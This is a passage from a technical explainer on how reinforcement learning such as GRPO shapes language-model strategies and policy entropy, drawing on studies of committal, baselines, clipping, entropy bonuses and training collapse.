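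A miss does no harm if the group also teaches nothing else, and a GRPO group in which every attempt gets the same reward teaches nothing. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, therefore calculate how often a group produces an update and still misses a rare correct strategy. Let μ be the overall probability of success, τ the probability of the rare strategy, and N the group size. The probability is:

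(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term covers all groups without the rare strategy. Of these groups, the other two terms remove those in which every attempt succeeds and those in which every attempt fails. If the rewards in the shopping example are success rates, μ is 0.514 and τ is 0.01.

| Group size | Probability of an update that misses careful searching |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 84% |
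| 8 | 92% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

The risk of losing a rare strategy is highest with medium-sized groups, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually contain the rare strategy. Medium-sized groups are also what people tend to use when their computing budget is limited.

A strategy's share does not always fall when a group misses it. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so in this simple model the logit of an unsampled strategy does not change, and its probability changes only because the other logits move. While quick buying holds 90% and is losing share, careful searching gains slightly even from groups that miss it. This changes once comparing has taken over. Suppose comparing holds 90%, quick buying 9% and careful searching still 1%, and that each strategy always earns its average reward. Two thirds of groups of 16 then contain both common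 strategies but no careful search, and every such group lowers the careful strategy's share. About 15% of groups do contain it, and each of those raises its share by about five times as much as an average miss lowers it, so gains and losses nearly cancel. The exact gradient still points towards careful searching, but over any short stretch of training, luck has more effect on the strategy's share.

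Plyusov and colleagues simulated a larger version with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of it became concentrated on a small subset of them, while the other correct actions lost probability. To counter this, they shrank the advantages in groups with a high success rate, which helped language models solve more mathematics problems when they had many attempts.

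A strategy can disappear through sampling noise even when it is as good as the alternatives. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) derives replicator equations for several training methods. In its analysis, GRPO leaves the ratio between two correct solutions unchanged on average, but nothing restores the ratio after it shifts by chance. This resembles genetic drift, in which a neutral gene variant can take over a small population by luck. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so larger batches slow the drift but don't eliminate it.

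### How early luck becomes commitment

Researchers studied the more dangerous effect of sampling in *bandits*, tasks in which the agent makes one choice and immediately gets a reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes a bandit with two options, which have fixed rewards of 1 and 0. The researchers trained a policy with the natural gradient, estimated from one sampled choice at a time, and subtracted a baseline of −1 from each reward.

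The worse option's reward of 0 is above the baseline of −1, so choosing that option makes the policy more likely to choose it again. Suppose the policy starts at even odds with a step size of 0.5. If it picks the worse option first, the probability of picking the better one falls from 50% to 27%. A second wrong pick lowers it to 16% and a third to 9%. Multiplying the probabilities of successive wrong picks, including the first, shows that 24% of runs never try the better option. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the trials got stuck on the worse option, with the highest rate at the largest step size.

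Chung and colleagues named this behaviour *committal*. Textbooks present the baseline as a way to reduce noise, and the choice of baseline also affects committal when the amount of noise is the same. The researchers showed this by comparing two equally noisy baselines, one above the noise-minimising value and one equally far below it. With the lower baseline, policies quickly settled on a single option, sometimes the wrong one. With the higher baseline, every run found the best option, although some took longer. They also constructed a three-option problem in which the least noisy baseline can lock the policy onto the second-best option, while a noisier one always leads to the best.

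That noisier baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, and could be 0.8 in the shopping example. Quick buying and comparing would then both lose probability whenever the agent tried them, so careful searching would gain probability even from groups that didn't include it. GRPO's group mean starts near 0.51 instead, so comparing usually gets a positive advantage. However, choosing a baseline of 0.8 requires knowing the best strategy's reward, and a developer seldom knows this for a strategy the agent has barely tried.

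Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea into a general test. They suppose that an agent draws the same poor action at every step, and ask how quickly the total probability of all other actions shrinks. If it shrinks like 1/t after t steps, the chance of an unbroken run is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/4)…, which tends to zero, so the agent eventually tries something else. If it shrinks like 1/t², the product tends to one half, so half of such runs never end. Mei and colleagues call the exponent the *committal rate*, and prove that an algorithm is certain to reach the best action only if this rate is at most 1 for every poor action.

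The plain gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Without a suitable baseline, the natural gradient's rate is infinite, because the probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially. The natural gradient finds careful searching about twelve times as fast as the plain gradient when gradients are exact. When they are sampled, however, its infinite committal rate means it can settle permanently on any of the three strategies, whereas the plain gradient reaches the best one in the long run.

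Mei and colleagues also prove a trade-off for a broad class of algorithms that have no outside information about which action is best. Such an algorithm can be certain of finding the best action or have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. They use this to explain why the same reinforcement-learning code can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. Running several seeds and keeping the best is a legitimate way to handle this. If 22% of runs fail, the chance that five independent runs all fail is 0.05%. For large language models, however, five complete training runs may be too expensive.

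These theorems concern a single decision with noise-free rewards, but Chung and colleagues observed similar behaviour in a task with many steps. Their agent moved through a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms. Two nearby goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and a distant one gave a reward of 1. With a low baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached none of the goals within the time limit.

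GRPO's baseline prevents the simplest kind of runaway. If every attempt in a group follows the same strategy and earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the update does not make that strategy more likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) gives theoretical support for using an average as the baseline. It proves that subtracting the policy's true expected reward can make the sampled natural gradient reach the best action, and attributes this to less committal updates. A group mean only estimates that expected reward, and the estimate is poor when the group has few attempts.

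### When mistakes correct themselves

An agent that learns from its own attempts also has an advantage over one that learns from a fixed dataset, because when it wrongly favours an action, it tries that action often and collects evidence against it. *DisCor* (2020) calls this *corrective feedback*. Suppose an agent overestimates the value of clicking "Buy Now" immediately. It clicks, the purchase fails, and it lowers its estimate. An agent trained on a fixed dataset with no such purchases might never correct the error.

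*DisCor* also explains why this correction can fail in methods that learn values by *bootstrapping*, which means training each estimate towards a target based on the method's own estimates for later states. If those later estimates are wrong, visiting the state again only trains the agent towards another wrong value. Methods such as GRPO avoid that particular problem because they score whole attempts by their actual outcomes.

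In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what failed attempts contribute to training language models. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that ignored every attempt with a negative advantage. On Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, ordinary GRPO produced more distinct equations over the course of training, because making wrong answers less likely left room for other attempts. Without the failed attempts, token entropy (the variety in the model's choice of tokens) collapsed, and more responses to mathematics problems ended in repeated text.

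Correction is more reliable at removing a mistake than at finding the best replacement, because it does not direct the freed probability to the best remaining strategy. In the softmax model, lowering the logit of quick buying raises the probabilities of the other two strategies by the same percentage. Since comparing starts with nine times the probability of careful searching, it gains nine times as much of what quick buying loses.

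The baseline must also be higher than a wrong action's reward for the update to make that action less likely. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO's group mean can fail to meet this condition when rewards give partial credit. Suppose four attempts at a programming task earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and all four programs are wrong. The mean is 0.175, so the last attempt gets a positive advantage and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. *CoRPO* prevents this by keeping the baseline at or above a minimum standard of correctness.

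The agent corrects a mistake when it keeps sampling better alternatives and the mistake scores below the baseline. The mistake is amplified if it earns a positive advantage, or if the alternatives become rare before the agent has had time to compare them. Chung and colleagues show one way to guarantee correction in bandits, which is to collect data with a separate policy that gives every action a minimum probability and to reweight the results with importance ratios. The minimum may shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t. This is easy to arrange for three options, but a long task has far too many possible trajectories for every one to keep a useful minimum.

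### Strategies that share weights

The three-strategy model makes two assumptions that do not hold when training a large network. It assumes that the optimiser has exact gradients, whereas sampling only estimates them, and that each strategy has its own logit. In a language model, all strategies share the same weights, so reinforcing one can raise or lower the probability of another that was not in the sampled group. For example, if comparing products teaches the agent to read product pages closely, it may get better at careful searching without ever sampling that strategy.

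The model also treats each strategy's reward as fixed. A real agent may be bad at careful searching at first and earn 1.0 only after practice. A strategy that would be best after practice can therefore start with a negative advantage, and then its probability falls toward zero even under the replicator equation. Real optimisers also use clipping and adaptive step sizes, so their updates don't exactly match either the natural gradient or the plain one.

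Still, a network can behave much like a mixture of separate strategies. Barzdukas and colleagues built such a mixture by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the two sets contained identical questions. Training had changed the probability of each strategy much more than the strategies themselves. The experiment shows that this can happen in a neural network, but it is weaker evidence of how often it happens in models whose strategies aren't explicitly named.

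In 2019, Schaul and colleagues studied a harmful effect of shared weights that they called *ray interference*. It occurs only when learning one skill interferes with another and the agent learns each skill more slowly when it performs that skill badly.

In their smallest example, an agent faces two situations that call for opposite actions, and one shared weight pushes it towards the same action in both. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time in the first situation and 30% in the second, their equations give a rate of improvement of −0.003 for the first and 0.069 for the second, so the weaker skill gets worse while the stronger one improves. The stronger skill stops interfering once the agent has mastered it, but by then the weaker one succeeds so rarely that there is almost no data to learn it from. Average reward then hardly changes for a long time.

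In 20% of simulated runs that started from low performance, the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less for a stretch. With eight skills, the agent tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Using separate networks solved the problem by stopping the interference, and so did choosing actions uniformly at random, which gave the weak skill a steady supply of data. Mixing in just 10% random actions is enough that learning no longer stops at zero performance. Random actions suit a task with a handful of actions better than one that requires a long sequence of correct ones.

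### Strategy collapse in language models

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) try to apply the replicator argument to real networks. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. They observed runs that improved for a while and then abruptly lost most of their accuracy, and they argue that this happened because the models had run out of distinct strategies.

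Huang and colleagues define a strategy using the gradients of trajectories rather than the meaning of their text. For each trajectory, they take the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. The dot product of two such gradients shows how much reinforcing one trajectory raises or lowers the probability of the other. Roughly, two trajectories belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and have nearly the same effect on all the other trajectories in the sample. To test the definition, they had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the solution methods in correct answers to mathematics problems. Answers that used the same method reinforced each other much more strongly than answers that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on each other.

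In the derivation, a weight update changes each trajectory's probability by an amount that depends on the sampled trajectories' advantages and on these dot products. Within a strategy, each trajectory's share then follows a noisy version of the replicator equation. A trajectory's fitness is an average over all training problems, so a correct but specialised method can lose to a cruder one that helps on more problems. Huang and colleagues argue that the dot products and advantages change much more slowly than the strategies' shares and can therefore be treated as constant for a limited number of steps. If the strategies' fitnesses are fixed and unequal, one strategy ends up with nearly all the probability for a given problem. The theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO.

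The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that dot products stay constant. Training changes the features a network uses, and therefore how its trajectories affect one another. The theorem also requires a very small learning rate relative to response length, although Huang and colleagues choose conditions that match common settings.

Concentration alone does not explain why accuracy collapses, because a model that had settled on one correct method for each problem would still solve them all. Huang and colleagues add a second theorem, that a given accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and they argue that training eventually leaves the model with fewer. This argument also assumes, among other things, that different problems rarely share an answer. They acknowledge that this assumption fails on GPQA, a science test with four answer choices per question, where concentration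 need not cause a collapse. The tendency to concentrate is therefore better supported than the claim that it causes every sudden loss of accuracy.

A fixed KL penalty may not preserve a second strategy. Under a penalty with weight β, the best achievable policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β). In the shopping example with β = 0.01, the 0.4 difference in reward between careful searching and comparing multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the penalty does almost nothing to preserve the less rewarded strategy.

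Huang and colleagues measure whether the attempts in a group push the model's outputs in the same direction, as an early warning of falling accuracy. They add up the attempts' gradients with respect to the output logits, square the length of the sum, and divide by the sum of the individual squared lengths. This ratio is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and equals the group size if they are identical. It stayed close to 1 in untrained models, and they used those values to set an alarm threshold of 1.013. During GRPO training, the ratio crossed that threshold well before accuracy fell.

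Mesh Learning is a proposed remedy with two parts. Before training, another model writes four short descriptions of different solution methods for each problem, and the model being trained attempts the problem with each of them. Training then penalizes the model if any method gains probability much faster than the others, relative to the model before training. At test time the model has to propose a method itself.

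On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best standard method. For the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were 13.3% and 10.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the larger gain amounts to about four problems. On MATH-500, a larger test, the gains were 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Qwen3-4B scored 56.4% with Mesh Learning and 52.2% with DAPO.

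A control experiment supports the explanation better than the headline scores do. When Huang and colleagues gave GRPO the same method descriptions without the balancing penalty, Qwen3-4B stayed at 43.3% on AIME 2026. Exposure to several strategies was evidently not enough, and training also had to keep some strategies from displacing the others. All of these tests use single responses to mathematics, science or programming questions. Writing four complete strategies in advance would be much harder for a 50-turn agent task, because the sensible next step depends on what the agent finds along the way.

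## How updates raise and lower the policy's randomness

Policy entropy eventually falls when one strategy displaces the others, but it can rise first. The shopping agent's three strategies start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, for an entropy of about 0.36. Under the natural gradient, entropy rises to about 0.97 as careful searching catches up with quick buying, then falls towards zero as careful searching takes over. An update can therefore make a policy more or less random, depending on which actions it reinforces and how probable they already are.

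### Entropy and covariance

Suppose an update changes the logit of each action i by a small amount Δzᵢ, and let m be the average of these changes, weighted by the actions' probabilities. By the earlier growth formula for softmax policies, each probability then changes by:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m)

Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and its derivative with respect to pᵢ is −(log pᵢ + 1). The 1 makes no difference, because probabilities always sum to one and their changes therefore sum to zero. Multiplying the derivatives by the changes and adding them up gives:

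ΔH ≈ −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ · (Δzᵢ − m) = −Cov(log p, Δz)

The covariance is positive if more probable actions tend to get larger logit increases. Such an update lowers entropy, while one that tends to give larger increases to improbable actions raises it.

Reward enters this rule only through Δz. In the shopping example, the rarer strategies have higher advantages, so the covariance is negative. Entropy initially rises by 0.040 per unit of time under the natural gradient and by 0.0045 under the plain gradient.

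In language models, by contrast, pretraining has usually already made sensible tokens more probable than poor ones, so probable tokens also tend to earn higher advantages. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the covariance rule to such models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* and found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain why entropy kept falling.

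### When rewarding an action raises entropy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, first consider an update that changes a single logit. If the logit of action k rises by ε, the rule becomes:

ΔH ≈ −ε · pₖ(H + log pₖ)

The bracket is zero when pₖ = exp(−H). Rewarding an action lowers entropy if its probability is above this threshold and raises entropy if it is below. Penalizing an action has the reverse effect.

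The threshold is easier to interpret as 1/exp(H), where exp(H) is the effective number of options. With n equally probable actions, exp(H) equals n and the threshold is 1/n. The shopping agent has about 1.43 effective options, so its threshold is about 0.70, and quick buying is the only strategy whose probability exceeds it.

A real policy-gradient step changes all the logits at once. Reinforcing a sampled action k raises its logit by α(1 − pₖ) and lowers every other action's logit by α times that action's probability, where α combines the step size and the advantage. Wang and colleagues show that entropy then falls if pₖ(H + log pₖ) exceeds its average under the policy, rather than if it exceeds zero. The table gives first-order changes in entropy for the shopping agent.

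| Reinforced strategy | Probability | Only its own logit rises, by 0.1 | Full step with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick buying | 0.90 | −0.023 | −0.004 |
| Comparing | 0.09 | +0.018 | +0.037 |
| Careful searching | 0.01 | +0.004 | +0.023 |

The signs agree here, but they can differ when an action's probability is close to the threshold. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.39. Raising only the second action's logit lowers entropy slightly, but a full step that reinforces the same action raises it.

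A model samples probable tokens more often and therefore reinforces them more often, but entropy falls on average only if those tokens also earn higher advantages. Suppose every strategy earned the same positive advantage. In nine updates out of ten, the agent would reinforce quick buying and entropy would fall by 0.004. In the tenth, it would reinforce a rarer strategy and entropy would rise by 0.036 on average, canceling the nine decreases. Wang and colleagues prove that these effects always cancel for small on-policy updates when advantages are equal.

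### The trade between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues studied 11 models and four reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Recipe* (2025), which documents the experiments for users of the open training library verl, describes the models as mainly from the Qwen2.5 family. The policy's entropy collapsed early in training when nothing was done to preserve it. According to *Entropy Collapse*, a set of notes on the paper, the policy lost 73% of its entropy and made 76% of its total performance gain in the first 200 training steps.

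Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to performance R and entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 33% at an entropy of 1, 44% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so performance can't exceed b − a. A curve fitted to only the first 36 steps predicted the final mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models with an average error of about half a percentage point.

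The smooth curve relating entropy to accuracy is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. Entropy fell and accuracy rose over the same period, so such a curve could fit even if neither caused the other. If the curve described a necessary trade-off, keeping entropy high would limit accuracy.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for entropy whenever it dropped below 0.37, its level before training. The model finished with an entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.02 under ordinary GRPO, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 45.0%. The fitted curve therefore describes training without entropy control, and its ceiling need not apply to other methods.

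### Restricting a few influential tokens

Cui and colleagues proposed two ways to slow the collapse, both based on the covariance rule. For each sampled token, they subtract the batch average from its log-probability and from its advantage, then multiply the two differences. Most of the products are small, but a few are very large and positive.

Clip-Cov picks a small random sample of tokens whose products lie within a chosen high range and sets their gradients to zero. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula and uses the method as a baseline. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest products in the update but penalizes the policy for moving away from its old probabilities at those positions. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to the top 0.02% of tokens.

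verl gives the following scores in per cent. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks. Clip-Higher is an older method that loosens the upper clipping limit.

| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

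When entropy had levelled off under GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov also scored higher, which is further evidence that entropy and score do not trade off at a fixed rate. The benefit was much larger for the 32-billion-parameter model and on the hardest competitions. On the easier MATH-500, KL-Cov raised that model's score by only 0.4 points.

Jin and colleagues got a less favourable result with their own model. Clip-Cov raised its final entropy from 0.02 to 0.21, but average accuracy stayed at 45.0%. Pass@64, the share of tasks solved by at least one of 64 attempts, rose from 71.3% to 75.8%. A control that removed the same share of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages, reached 44.9% accuracy and 73.1% pass@64. Choosing tokens by covariance apparently helped the model solve more problems with repeated attempts, but part of the benefit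 came from weakening the positive updates.

### Why two tests of the rule gave different answers

Predicting entropy changes from rewards takes two steps, first predicting logit changes from the advantages and then predicting entropy changes from the logit changes. Jin and colleagues tested both steps together and found little predictive power. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested only the second step and found that logit changes predict entropy changes very well.

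| | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared log-probability with | Advantage, and advantage times probability | Measured change in logits |
| Tokens covered | Sampled tokens | Whole vocabulary |
| Interval | Consecutive training steps | Consecutive saved checkpoints |
| Training runs | One model under five settings | Eleven runs with two model sizes |
| Result | Weak rank correlations | Correct direction in 42 of 44 cases |

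Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods and left out the one run that failed. They measured how much each logit changed between checkpoints and put those changes into the covariance formula to predict changes in entropy. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.986 with the observed changes and a median relative error of 12.7%. Since the formula follows from calculus, the results mainly show that its first-order approximation stayed accurate over the distance between checkpoints.

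Jin and colleagues had to use the advantages as a proxy for the logit changes. They suggest that the optimiser explains the weak correlations. The theory assumes plain gradient steps, but they trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Two tokens with equal advantages can then get quite different logit changes. They did not repeat the runs with plain gradient steps, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

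The results are compatible because advantages can predict a single step's logit changes poorly even when those changes determine entropy almost exactly. However, Cui and colleagues reported that covariance and entropy change matched exactly in their runs, so how strongly advantages and entropy are linked may depend on the set-up.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the optimiser isn't the whole explanation. They used Adam, which rescales steps in a similar way. Entropy fell when they updated the model only on tokens from correct answers that were above the exp(−H) threshold, and rose when they used only the tokens below it. With tokens from incorrect answers, both effects reversed. The predicted direction therefore held under an adaptive optimiser when the intervention covered many tokens over many steps. Single steps are noisier, which may also have weakened the correlations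 that Jin and colleagues measured.

Wang and colleagues then used their formula to filter out the tokens with the most extreme effects on entropy, mainly in incorrect answers. On 500 held-out problems, one version of the filter raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 53.0% to 61.9%, and another raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 48.0% to 49.7%. On three other models, accuracy differed from GRPO's by −0.7 to +1.4 points. Training for one of these, InternLM3, kept collapsing under ordinary GRPO but remained stable with the filter.

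### The two sides of clipping

Clipping is meant to limit the size of updates, but it also changes entropy. The importance ratio measures relative change, so its two limits (usually 0.8 and 1.2) affect rare and common actions differently.

Suppose careful searching has a probability of 0.01 and a positive advantage. Its probability reaches the upper limit at 0.012. Quick buying, at 0.90, can never reach its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The upper limit therefore stops the growth of rare actions, and that growth is the kind of change that raises entropy.

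If careful searching has a negative advantage instead, its probability reaches the lower limit at 0.008, where clipping stops it from shrinking further and so preserves entropy. Quick buying reaches its lower limit only at 0.72, which takes a logit change more than five times as large. Clipping at the lower limit therefore raises entropy, whereas clipping at the upper limit lowers it.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive these effects in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by splitting the first-order change in entropy into three parts: one from the rewards without clipping, and one from each clipping limit. To isolate the effects of the limits, they consider random rewards. The advantages then contain no information about which actions are good, and the reward part averages zero, so any systematic change in entropy must come from clipping.

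The directions of these entropy changes follow from the fact that pretrained language models put most of their probability on a few tokens, and they may not hold for other distributions. Park and colleagues report that training on random rewards lowered entropy across a broad set of model families. The clipped objective makes a model more decisive even when the rewards carry no information, which offers an explanation for the earlier finding that random rewards could improve the benchmark scores of Qwen models.

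Jin and colleagues varied the clipping limits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch of data. With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1, so clipping does nothing.

| Setting | Clipping band | Final entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.80 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Looser lower limit | 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
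| Tighter lower limit | 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No clipping | None | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Every change in entropy was in the direction that Park and colleagues predict. Removing both limits raised entropy, so under the default settings the upper limit must have lowered entropy more than the lower limit raised it. Clip-Higher had by far the largest effect, and raised entropy above its starting level of 0.37. It has no target entropy, so entropy can keep rising. Accuracy varied by less than three points, even though the highest entropy was more than 30 times the lowest.

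Clipping may also explain another of Jin and colleagues' results. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and at 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. They attribute the difference to probable tokens being sampled more often, but this can't be the full explanation, given the cancellation that Wang and colleagues proved. Only the upper limit could take effect in the positive-only run, and only the lower limit in the negative-only run. Clipping would therefore have pushed entropy in the observed directions, though other causes probably contributed.

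### Entropy bonuses over long outputs

A more direct way to preserve randomness is to reward it. The objective becomes the expected reward plus αH, where H is the policy's entropy and α sets the size of the **entropy bonus**. The technique is standard in robotics and simulated games, where the agent often has around ten possible actions, most of them harmless.

A language model chooses from a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which are wrong in any given place. The entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not it is useful. An even choice between two sensible tokens has an entropy of 0.69. A model that gives one sensible token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over 100,000 nonsensical tokens has an entropy of 0.77, so its bonus would be larger.

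*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leakage becomes more harmful as outputs get longer. If the model puts a total probability of ε on invalid tokens at each position, the chance that all T tokens are valid is (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.0001, this is 95% for 512 tokens and 44% for 8,192. The calculation assumes that any invalid token ruins the output. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes would fail much less often, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task with recovery.

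They tested the argument by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different limits on output length. On MATH, a set of competition problems, bonuses of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped when the limit was 512 tokens. At 4,096 tokens and above, every bonus they tried reduced accuracy. On Countdown, the game of reaching a target number, the same small bonuses helped at a limit of 32 tokens, but even the smaller one gave no benefit at 512.

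On Countdown, a bonus of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero.

Huang and colleagues say that a bonus over the whole vocabulary makes valid long reasoning statistically impossible. Their results support this for the largest bonus on Countdown, but small bonuses did little harm. In the main comparison, with token limits of 8,192 on MATH and 512 on Countdown, a bonus of 0.001 lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by less than one point on each task and slightly improved the 7-billion-parameter model.

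Their alternative, Trust Region Entropy (TRE), rewards randomness only among plausible tokens. One version uses the two most probable tokens at each position. The other, TRE-P, uses the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities total at least 0.99, so the set shrinks when the model is confident. The name comes from TRPO, where a trust region limits how far an update can move the policy, but here it means a set of tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

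| Method | 1.5B, MATH | 1.5B, Countdown | 7B, MATH | 7B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| PPO with a plain bonus | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| PPO with KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| PPO with TRE-P | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

TRE-P's lead over KL-Cov is at most half a point, except on Countdown with the larger model. The comparison also uses an unusual version of KL-Cov that penalizes the top 20% of tokens, a thousand times the share used in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*. The evidence that TRE beats a plain bonus is stronger, because those two methods differ mainly in which tokens they cover. Huang and colleagues did not test outputs of 128,000 tokens or more, where leakage should matter most.

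### Why total entropy is a poor guide

The methods so far treat falling entropy as a problem to solve. But entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate the two cases by splitting the entropy of whole trajectories according to whether they succeed. If p is the probability of success and H(p) is the entropy of the two outcomes, then:

total entropy = H(p) + p × (entropy among successes) + (1 − p) × (entropy among failures)

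Suppose successful trajectories have an entropy of 2 and failed ones an entropy of 4. If training raises the success rate from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, total entropy falls from 3.69 to 2.53, even though successful trajectories remain as varied as before.

Training logs usually show token entropy averaged over successful and failed attempts together, with no term for the uncertainty about whether an attempt will succeed. Yu and colleagues found that token entropy was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones in all 12 trained models. When they compared successes and failures on the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. High entropy can therefore mean that a model is still producing many different wrong answers.

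Across their six methods, accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with entropy. One method, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0% of MATH-500 problems when always choosing the most probable token, compared with 71.8% for GRPO and 36.0% before training. But its pass@64 was only 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% before training. Low entropy seems to have reduced this model's performance only slightly on a single attempt and more over repeated attempts.

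Yu and colleagues also grouped correct answers by solution method and estimated how many methods each model still used. Every trained model used fewer methods than before, keeping 84% to 99.9% of the original variety. Models that kept more variety tended to have higher pass@64. This measure is more relevant to exploration than token entropy is, but the correlations come from six models of one size and five of the other.

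The correlation between entropy and accuracy also differs between models. Jin and colleagues found that, across several training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, higher entropy went with better instruction following, with a rank correlation of 0.63. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was −0.83. Entropy closely tracked variety in wording in both models, but a model can vary its wording without varying its approach.

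*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, similarly describes a run without Clip-Cov that kept its entropy while its accuracy fluctuated, and a run with Clip-Cov that took an early lead before its response length collapsed. Some other runs improved usefully while their entropy was low. The account recommends reading entropy alongside validation scores. Entropy can also rise or oscillate in multi-turn agents, so no single direction of change is a reliable warning sign.

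Training can fail badly with Clip-Cov, a method designed to protect entropy. Yu and colleagues used it to train the 7-billion-parameter model in the run they left out of their covariance test. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% and stayed near zero. Responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

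Around the failure, most updates contained no group with both successes and failures, so every advantage in them was zero. Clip-Cov could not help the model recover, because it only removes updates and there were almost none left to remove. Yu and colleagues trained each combination of model and method only once, so the run doesn't show that Clip-Cov caused the failure. Response length, the share of properly finished answers and differences in reward within groups would have been more direct warnings than total entropy.

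## Collapse and oscillation in the training of multi-turn agents

In the run that collapsed under Clip-Cov, the model answered each mathematics problem in a single response. Agents that act over many turns also collapse, and reports differ on how policy entropy changes as they do. In some runs, the agent's attempts become almost identical before its score falls, while in others the policy becomes more random, sometimes repeatedly.

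### The Echo Trap

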